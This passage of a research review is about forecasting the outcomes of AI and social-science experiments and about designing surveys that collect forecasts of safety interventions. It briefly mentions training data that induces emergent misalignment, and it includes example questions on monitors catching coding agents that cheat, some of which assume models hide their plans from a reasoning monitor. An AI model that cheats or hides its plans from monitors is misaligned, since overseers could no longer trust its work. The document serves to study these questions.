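| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Best frontier model, asked directly | 0.653 | |
| Open model trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
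| Each failure's rate in earlier runs | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the full system's four inputs | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Full system | 0.801 | 0.134 |

A reference-class baseline, which predicts each failure at its rate in earlier runs, ranked the cases better than any frontier model asked directly. However, it gives each failure the same forecast on every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between datasets. For any single failure, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, while the full system averages 0.79.

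In the full system, one language model inspects the dataset and another scores how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple regression then combines these scores with the failure's past rate and the target model's rate before training. When GPT-5.6 Sol combined the same inputs itself, it ranked the cases almost as well as the full system, but its probabilities were less accurate than each failure's past rate.

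These forecasts are about whether data will cause harm, so an optimistic forecaster would give probabilities that are too low. The open model made this error before it was trained on past outcomes, much like the researchers who found emergent misalignment so surprising. A "yes" also doesn't imply a large effect, since the failure rate rose by less than one percentage point in 15% of the "yes" cases outside the harmless datasets.

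Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which training examples to delete, which is itself a safety intervention. Training GPT-4.1 on 1,000 ordinary conversations added 1.28 points of misalignment. Deleting the 244 examples chosen with the forecasts reduced this to 1.17, but deleting 244 at random, the natural baseline, reduced it to 0.73. On a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, the chosen deletions reduced the added misalignment from 2.05 points to 0.92, while random deletions raised it to 4.08.

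### Do models exaggerate the effect of a new idea?

Bansal and colleagues had language models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight past data-science competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score for each change. The models correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 69% to 82% of the 269 changes with usable results.

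Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. For changes that moved the score by 2 standard deviations, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had predicted 1.2 on average. But this comparison groups changes by their results, which someone using a forecast doesn't know yet. It also makes even an ideal forecaster look too cautious, because the most extreme results are partly unforeseeable.

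The slope of the line that predicts results from forecasts can also be calculated from the published figures. It is R²/b, where b is the slope of the line that predicts forecasts from results. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, so when it forecasts a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averages about 0.8 standard deviations. By this measure, all five models exaggerate the changes they forecast.

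R²/b is also the multiplier that minimises the forecasts' squared error. The last column of the table gives the squared error of the raw forecasts divided by the squared error of always predicting no change. This ratio is 1 − 2b + b²/R² if predicted and actual changes both average about zero.

| Model | b | R² | Best multiplier (R²/b) | Squared error relative to "no change" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
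| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

All five models therefore beat the zero baseline, though Kimi K3 only narrowly. Vivalt recommends multiplying human forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform by about a half, and the models' forecasts need less shrinking than that. The models were also no more optimistic about changes they had proposed than other models were about the same changes.

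Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasts within a research project, where the model could see the earlier experiments and their scores. They compared predictions for 1,173 experiments with two naive rules. One rule predicts that the next score will equal the last one, and the other predicts that it will equal the best so far. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive experiments in that project. On this scale, the last-score rule had an error of 0.608 and the best-score rule had an error of 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because results vary by chance. Recent models have closed about half of the gap between the last-score rule and this limit, which implies an error of about 0.41, lower than that of either rule.

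Language models forecast experiments more accurately when they are given past results. Wang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with a reference-class rule that finds the most similar past experiments and predicts their median result. In five tests, the rule had results from the same set-up. The model's average error was larger than the rule's in all five when it had no past results, although the difference was negligible in one, and smaller in all five when it had the same results as the rule. In a test that involved training a small model to solve mathematics problems, the average error was 1.58 percentage points for the model alone, 1.15 for the rule and 0.91 for the model with past results.

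The rule did much worse when the past results came from other set-ups. In one case it predicted that a change to the optimiser (the procedure that updates a model's weights) would improve the model by 0.018 on a measure of text prediction, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But this model already used an optimiser of that kind, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without seeing any past results, had predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035. Forecasts based on steering experiments on other models could go wrong in the same way.

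### Choosing the highest forecasts

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to propose improvements to language models, using the gains predicted by a second model as the reward. This is an extreme case of the winner's curse, because the training keeps favouring proposals whose gains the second model overestimates.

In a version where the forecaster never received new results, the share of proposal pairs it ranked correctly fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance. It predicted that one optimiser change would bring gains of 0.7 to 1.25, in units scaled to each task, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. The proposing model still learned to suggest this change more often, from 30% to 79% of its proposals for that set-up.

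To address this, Lin and colleagues periodically ran some of the highest-rated proposals and showed the forecaster the results. The forecaster still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at the end, and the share of proposals with the bad optimiser change fell to 8%. Running randomly chosen proposals instead helped less, probably because it missed many of the overrated ones. A laboratory that uses forecasts to choose safety projects has the same reason to check its highest forecasts first.

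### Simulated survey respondents

For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how different Americans would respond in each condition, then predicted each effect as the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions.

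*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. But Wang and colleagues note that the predicted effects were systematically too large. One plausible reason is that simulated respondents take in the whole message, while many real ones skim it.

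Rescaling the forecasts can correct this kind of error without changing their correlation with the true effects. It can also affect whether the forecasts beat the zero baseline. If effects average about zero, forecasts with correlation r do worse than that baseline when their standard deviation is more than 2r times that of the true effects. For a correlation of 0.85, the threshold is 1.7 times.

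### Good rankings and good sizes

A test in which forecasters only pick the better of two methods can't detect over-optimism, because exaggerating every effect by the same factor doesn't change which method they pick.

Accurately predicting effect sizes doesn't guarantee good choices either. One of Wang and colleagues' tests aimed to make a model write text faster. Given past results, Opus 5 had an average error of 1.34 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 13.18 for the reference-class rule. But when each had to choose three of 16 settings, Opus 5's best choice was on average 2.53 tokens per second slower than the best setting available, while the rule's was only 1.62 slower. This is probably because settings that damaged the model's text counted as zero speed. Identifying those settings greatly reduces the average error but doesn't help much in choosing among the good ones.

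### Results the model may have seen

A model that has already read a result may be remembering it instead of forecasting, a problem called leakage. Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to have appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and let the system search only for older papers. When they also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas, its accuracy fell from 77% to 63.6%. Leakage might have raised the earlier score, but some of the unpublished ideas came from an AI system and may have been harder to judge.

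Mule and colleagues' main test set is more exposed to leakage because its ideas come from the same years as the training examples, so they built a second set of 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later. The competitions that Bansal and colleagues used are old and public, so models may have been trained on accounts of what worked in them, even though the proposed changes were new. Jaffe and Sherburn kept their tasks secret. Many of the experiments in the social science study were published only after GPT-4's training data ended.

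Leakage can also come from the question itself. Wen and colleagues used a model to write their summaries. It had access to the results and was told to leave them out, but its wording could still favour the winner. Mule and colleagues checked their test summaries by hand and removed any remaining results.

Forecasts of published safety techniques would be especially prone to contamination, since a model may have been trained on both the original paper and the attacks that later broke the defence. Human forecasters can have the same problem, so Wen and colleagues asked their experts whether they had read about the ideas before, and discarded three of 225 answers from people who had read about both. A language model's answer to that question would be much less reliable, so an evaluator has to use results that appeared after the model's training data ends.

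## How to collect forecasts of safety experiments

To find out whether alignment researchers overestimate how well their interventions work, a study needs interventions whose effects nobody knows yet, several groups to forecast those effects, and a team that will run every experiment and publish every result. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety, but social scientists have tried most of the design choices. Some of those choices can create or hide over-optimism on their own.

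### Which interventions to include

Organisers who pick the interventions will tend to choose famous successes or famous failures, and either choice largely determines the result. A selection rule fixed in advance avoids this. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) selected studies by journal and date, covering papers from 2010 to 2015. A safety version could list every refusal-training, steering and monitoring method that a few named conferences accept in a six-month period, then draw 40 at random.

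For judging new ideas, a list of planned experiments would be better than a list of accepted papers, because it would include the ideas that fail and never become papers. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, started from public registries where economists describe their trials in advance. Alignment research has no widely used registry, but funders and fellowship programmes could list every project that started in a given month.

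The organisers should also commit to running every experiment they draw from the list, and should count a technique's failure as a result rather than as missing data. If safety teams quietly dropped the outcomes that didn't work, the remaining results would be too good and the forecasts would look less inflated than they were. Many questions can be lost before the end of a study. Language models wrote 14,103 questions from the registrations of Vivalt's 39 papers, but only 5,307 matched a reported result, and 1,459 were left after the remaining conversions and checks.

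The timing of forecast requests can distort the sample in the opposite direction. Evans and colleagues reviewed papers that collected forecasts and found that many researchers asked for them only after seeing their own findings. Effects were more concentrated around zero when researchers had not registered the study before seeing the results. Evans and colleagues suspect that people with null results collect forecasts to show that the null is surprising. Suppose forecasters predict a 5-point effect for each of ten techniques, and five have a 10-point effect while the other five have none. The forecasts are right on average, but if only the teams with null results ask for them, the forecasters appear to overestimate by 5 points every time. This may explain some of the over-optimism in behavioural science, and it is another reason to fix the list first.

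Forecasters can still see part of the data. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* describes a study of teacher training in Rwanda whose organisers already had the control group's final results when they collected predictions. A safety study can similarly test the untreated model, show forecasters the result, and collect their forecasts before testing the intervention.

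### Wording the question

A question about a safety experiment has to name at least the model, the intervention, the behaviour and the comparison. Each question in the benchmark from Chen and colleagues covers one model, one dataset and one failure, and compares the trained model with the same model before training. To predict effect sizes, forecasters also need to know the metric, its units and the test.

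Participants can interpret even a carefully defined term differently. For a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote a detailed definition of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, but participants' written explanations showed signs that they had understood it differently. A trial run with five or six people who explain their answers aloud would take little effort and catch some of these problems.

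The control result has to be right, too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, and told them that the current figure was 2%. A later version of the source for that figure implied about 4.1%. The experts' cautious forecast of 9% was more than four times the figure they saw, but only about twice the revised one. Nobody knows what they would have forecast if they had seen the right figure.

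The following examples use real models, but the control results are invented. For refusal training, the question could be:

> Qwen3.5-4B complies with 32% of a set of 2,000 harmful requests. A research team will train three copies of it on 5,000 example refusals, with a different random seed for each copy, and then send each copy the same 2,000 requests. Nobody has used these requests to develop the training method. How many percentage points below 32% will the copies' average compliance rate be? A negative answer means you expect compliance to rise.

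For steering:

> When a user insists on a wrong answer, Qwen3.5-4B agrees with the user in 48% of 3,000 test conversations about medicine and law. Adding an instruction to correct mistakes politely lowers this to 35%. A research team will remove the instruction and subtract a "flattery" direction from the model's activations. The team will use 300 conversations about other subjects to find the direction and how strongly to subtract it for the best results. How many percentage points below 35% will the rate of agreement be? A negative number means you expect the subtraction to do worse than the instruction.

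And for monitoring:

> A research team has 1,000 transcripts in which a coding agent built on Kimi K3 cheated, and 10,000 in which it did not. A monitor built on Qwen3.5-4B reads only the agent's actions. With its threshold set to flag 1% of the honest transcripts, it catches 41% of the cheating. The team will now give the same monitor the agent's written reasoning as well, and reset the threshold so that it still flags 1% of the honest transcripts. Nobody has used any of these transcripts to develop the monitor. By how many percentage points will the detection rate change? A negative number means you expect it to fall.

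In the refusal question, a forecast of zero means that the training has no effect. In the steering question, it means that steering works no better than a prompt, and in the monitoring question, it means that reading the reasoning adds nothing. Each question also needs a second question about side effects, such as how many more harmless requests the model will refuse after the training.

The platform's guide recommends a description of one or two pages, which forecasters can keep open in another window, and a survey that takes 10 to 15 minutes. That is probably enough time for three or four safety experiments. Some experts will accept longer surveys, since Murphy and colleagues' panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each one. But there are few alignment researchers, and Vivalt points out that forecasters are more likely to ignore requests as they receive more of them.

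### The answer format

DellaVigna and colleagues used random assignment to test four features of the answer format. They collected 772 predictions from 106 people about three trials in Mozambique, Rwanda and Burkina Faso, and measured every forecast in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome.

| Feature | First version | Average forecast | Second version | Average forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
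| Size of the effect in a worked example | 0.1 SD | 0.16 | 0.3 SD | 0.17 |
| Units | Raw units | 0.16 | Standard deviations | 0.17 |
| Method of entry | Typing a number | 0.16 | Slider | 0.17 |
| Ends of the slider | ±0.5 SD | 0.12 | ±1.0 SD | 0.21 |

Only the ends of the slider affected people's answers, and the effect was large. The narrow slider shifted the whole distribution, perhaps because people took the ends of the scale as a hint about what was plausible. It didn't just cut off high answers, since only one person who used it chose the maximum.

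The difference between the two sliders is enough to change whether forecasters are judged over-optimistic. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, the average forecast from the narrow slider would be much more accurate than a forecast of zero, while the average from the wide slider would be slightly less accurate, with an error of 0.11 SD compared with 0.10 SD for the forecast of zero.

Typing a number avoids the problem, and the platform's guide warns that sliders are hard to use on phones. But typed answers were more scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.25 compared with 0.16 for sliders, perhaps partly because of typing errors. The guide suggests limiting what people can type. In a safety experiment where the compliance rate starts at 32%, the limits would be a fall of 32 points and a rise of 68. The survey could also repeat each answer in words ("you expect compliance to fall from 32% to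 20%") before accepting it.

A single best guess doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Murphy and colleagues asked experts for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and found that uncertainty within individual forecasts accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. Collecting only best guesses would have missed the uncertainty within forecasts. A full distribution gives the most information but takes the longest to enter.

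A sensible compromise is to ask for the mean and the 10th and 90th percentiles, as Vivalt did with language models. The mean suits scoring by squared error. About 80% of results should fall between the two percentiles, so they show whether forecasters who overestimated an effect knew they might be wrong. For five of Vivalt's six models, 75% to 83% of results fell in that range. The platform's guide also offers a five-step confidence scale, from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, but researchers can't score an answer like "somewhat confident" against a result.

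### Whom to ask

A good study would recruit the people who developed each method, other alignment researchers, machine-learning researchers outside safety, and trained forecasters. Comparing the forecasts of the three groups of researchers would help distinguish optimism about their own methods from optimism shared across the field. Trained forecasters know less about the methods but more about forecasting, so if their forecasts are the most accurate, a laboratory could improve its decisions by asking a few of them.

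Parry and colleagues made this last kind of comparison for the laboratory-skills trial. The median superforecaster expected 8% of novices to succeed with the internet alone and 16% with language models as well. The median virologist expected 30% and 40%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists misjudged the difficulty of the tasks by much more, but the two groups' medians imply similar effects from language models, 8 and 10 percentage points. Showing forecasters the control result would have removed most of the difference between the groups and left the difference in predicted effects, which is relevant to a study of over-optimism.

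Comparisons between groups of forecasters can mislead if the groups differ in more than one way. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts who were very worried about AI and superforecasters who were relatively sceptical, so they couldn't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of prior opinions. A safety study should ask all participants for their general view of AI risk and give them a short set of unrelated forecasting questions, then check whether the groups still differ among people with similar answers.

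A method may have only one or two developers, and one person's forecast is noisier than an average of 30. The evaluator should therefore compare individual developers with individual outsiders, or average the same number of people from each group. Outsiders' forecasts may still be mostly noise, since the NLP researchers Wen and colleagues tested did about as well as random guessing.

### Paying for accuracy

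Payment gives people a reason to think carefully, provided that it rewards the answer the study wants. For the mean, the payment could be

payment = $20 − $0.10 × (forecast − result)²

with both in percentage points. A miss of 5 points costs $2.50 and a miss of 10 costs $10. Because this is squared error with a minus sign, forecasters earn most on average by giving their true mean. The rule breaks down if payments can't go below zero, since someone who expects to miss by more than 14 points has nothing to lose by guessing wildly. One fix is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, with enough range that the chance never reaches zero.

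For a range from a 10th percentile l to a 90th percentile u, the standard penalty is

penalty = (u − l) + 10 × (distance by which the result falls outside the range)

A forecaster who gives a range of 2 to 12 points gets a penalty of 10, the width of the range, if the result is 9. If the result is 14, the penalty is 30, because missing the range by 2 points adds 20. A narrower range reduces the penalty for width but increases the risk of a large penalty for a miss.

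Simpler payment schemes can produce false evidence of over-optimism. *Forecasting Training Survey* (Barker, Karger and colleagues, 2025), run on the Social Science Prediction Platform, offered a fixed payment, through a lottery, for forecasts within certain bounds of the result. Suppose a researcher gives a technique a 60% chance of cutting harm by 10 points and a 40% chance of doing nothing. The expected cut is 6 points. But if the bounds are 3 points either way, a forecast of 6 never qualifies for the payment, while a forecast of 10 qualifies 60% of the time. If researchers gave every technique these odds, and the odds were right, forecasting 10 each time would make them appear to overestimate by 4 points on average. A prize for the most accurate person has a similar fault, because bold guesses come first more often than sensible ones.

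Developers pose a harder problem because they can influence the result. A developer who forecasts a 20-point cut can adjust the steering strength until the cut reaches 20 points, then stop. Evans and colleagues excluded from their review any study where collecting forecasts could affect the outcome, and they list strategic incentives among the drawbacks of forecasting. A developer might forecast high to impress a funder or low to make the result look surprising, and a $20 payment won't outweigh either motive.

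The best protection is to separate the roles. Developers hand over their final code before they forecast, an independent team runs the test, and nobody outside the study sees an individual's forecast. The organisers can also record developers' forecasts of their own methods but pay them only for forecasts of other people's methods.

### Combining the answers

A single mistaken forecast can distort the mean. Suppose seven people forecast cuts of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 60 points, where the last person has given a relative reduction instead of percentage points. The mean is 12 and the median is 4. If the true cut is 5, the group looks badly over-optimistic by the mean but slightly pessimistic by the median. The platform's guide suggests using the median or pulling in extreme values, and either is reasonable if the organisers choose before they see the data. However, the median can fail to reflect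 a minority who correctly expect a large effect. Publishing the mean as well takes little extra work.

The difference between two median forecasts can also differ from the median of each person's difference. Across all 77 of Parry and colleagues' forecasters, the two medians differed by 15 points, more than they did for either the superforecasters or the virologists alone. Organisers who want a typical forecast of the effect should ask for the effect directly, or calculate each person's difference before taking the median.

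Prediction markets are another way to combine opinions. In the replication markets that Evans and colleagues describe, each participant starts with $50 to $100 and trades contracts that pay $1 if a study replicates. Prices start at 50 cents, and an automated market maker adjusts them as people trade. A contract on effect size could pay one cent for each percentage point by which harm falls. Replication markets have predicted results slightly better than surveys, but traders see the current price, so a market can't show what each group believed on its own. Developers could also profit from inside knowledge. A study of over-optimism should collect private forecasts first and could open a market afterwards, with developers barred from trading on their own methods.

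### Conditional questions and small panels

Some of the most important forecasts concern settings that no one can test yet. A conditional question asks what people would expect if an earlier result came out a certain way. In their pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, and the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%.

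Most of the disagreement on this question therefore disappeared once both groups imagined the same evidence. A high score on a benchmark of day-long tasks hardly changed either group's forecast, because many participants already expected it. The groups still disagreed strongly about whether faster progress would lead to extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, even when both assumed the acceleration.

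Safety researchers could use the same method to find out which tests would change their minds. Suppose a researcher expects a monitor to catch 60% of cheating by next year's models if those models still describe their plans in their reasoning, and 20% if they don't. If the researcher thinks both cases are equally likely, the overall forecast is 40%. Checking whether the models still describe their plans would move the forecast up or down by 20 points, so it is a useful test. If the researcher were already 99% sure that the models will still describe their plans, the same check would almost certainly move the forecast by less than half a point.

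McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. They used interviews with 24 people to write 75 questions about the risk of human extinction from AI. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. They warn that the process takes a lot of work and that only eight people rated most of the questions.

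An evaluator can score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. Researchers can sometimes avoid this limitation by creating both cases in an experiment, for instance by testing the monitor on one model that writes out its plans and another that doesn't.

METR's pilot also shows that the median of a small panel is a poor estimate of what a field believes. Its eight experts disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and METR calls some of the combined figures fragile. Suppose eight people give probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The median is 5.5%, but it would be 1% without the highest answer and 10% without the lowest. METR also acknowledges that its experts were not a representative sample of AI researchers. A panel of this size is still useful for testing the wording of questions and finding out why people disagree.

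### More interventions or more forecasters

DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that 15 to 30 forecasters should be enough for ordinary effect-size questions. That is enough to measure what the group expects for one study. Measuring whether the group is generally too optimistic depends more on the number of interventions than on the number of forecasters.

Let the forecast minus the true effect vary for three reasons. The whole group misjudges some interventions more than others (standard deviation s), some people are habitually more optimistic than others (p), and the rest is scatter in individual answers (e). If F forecasters answer N questions in total about I interventions, with the work spread evenly, then

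variance of the estimated average bias = s²/I + p²/F + e²/N

Adding forecasters reduces the second and third terms but never the first.

Existing studies can provide rough values for these numbers. In DellaVigna and colleagues' question about HIV testing, forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.18 SD. For a behaviour that occurs about 30% of the time, that is about 8 percentage points, which roughly matches p = 4 and e = 7. For s, GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in Vivalt's study, typically missed by about 0.15 SD, or roughly 7 points. The table assumes these values and ignores noise in the experiments. The last column gives the smallest true bias that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

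| Interventions | Forecasters | Total forecasts | Standard error of the bias | Smallest detectable bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 2.4 points | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |
| 40 | 30 | 300 | 1.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 30 | 300 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |

In a study of ten interventions, recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the original 300 forecasts over 40 interventions cuts it by about 40%, and nobody has to make more forecasts. Each intervention then gets seven or eight forecasts, which is probably enough, since Evans and colleagues tentatively find that most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first five people. If alignment researchers overestimate effects by 5 points on average, a study would have only slightly better than an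 even chance of detecting this with ten interventions, but would very probably detect it with 40.

Ten questions about one steering method don't count as ten interventions, because a surprise about the method affects all ten. Vivalt had 1,459 questions but only 36 papers, so she averaged the errors within each paper and weighted the papers equally. A few papers still accounted for much of the error. Squared-error comparisons with a baseline depend heavily on the few interventions with large errors, so they may need more interventions than an estimate of bias does.

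Comparing groups is easier. If developers and their colleagues forecast the same 40 methods, a method that surprises everybody adds about the same error to both groups' forecasts, and most of that error cancels in the comparison.

### Remedies to test

A study that measures over-optimism can also test ways to reduce it. The simplest way is to show forecasters the average effect of similar earlier interventions before they make their forecasts. A random half of them could read, for example, that twelve earlier steering methods had cut flattery on held-out tests by an average of 4 points, with results from −2 to 13. The average must include failures, or it will push forecasts up.

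It is hard to guess whether such a reminder would work. In DellaVigna and colleagues' test, changing the effect in a worked example made no difference, but that number was only illustrative and gave forecasters no evidence. In Ahrenshop and colleagues' study, self-described experts hardly responded even to a failed pilot of the same programme. The test should measure squared error, because a reminder that lowers every forecast would also make correct forecasts of effective techniques too low.

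A second remedy leaves forecasters alone and corrects their answers. After a first round, the evaluator fits a line that predicts results from forecasts:

corrected forecast = a + c × forecast

Suppose the first round's forecasts averaged 14 points, the results averaged 6, and the slope c was 0.5. Then a is 6 − 0.5 × 14 = −1, and a new forecast of 20 is adjusted to −1 + 0.5 × 20 = 9. DellaVigna and Vivalt use the same idea to build "optimal forecasts", but also give more weight to people who have been accurate before. Each group of forecasters probably needs its own line. Three recent language models in Vivalt's study had slopes between 0.86 and 0.90, so their forecasts would need much less shrinking than most people's.

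One round may not be enough to learn the slope. If the group's forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 points and the results have a standard deviation of 7 around the line, then 20 interventions give the slope a standard error of about 0.2. An estimate of 0.5 could then reflect a true slope anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The evaluator also has to test the correction on a second round, because the line was chosen to fit the first. Payment should depend on the original forecasts. If researchers are paid on the corrected forecasts and know their numbers will be halved, they have a reason to double them first.

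The third remedy is to give a random half of the forecasters feedback after each round on how far they had overestimated effects and whether they had beaten the zero baseline. The Social Science Prediction Platform already runs a paid panel whose members can assess their own accuracy. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that panel members were more accurate than other users, but this could be due to motivation or selection rather than feedback.

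Personal feedback is noisy for the same reason that small studies are. With the values behind the table, a person's average error over ten interventions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a researcher with no bias could easily be told that they overestimated by 4 points on average. They might then lower forecasts that were fine. Feedback about the whole group's average error would be more reliable. A trial could assign forecasters to personal feedback, group feedback or no feedback.
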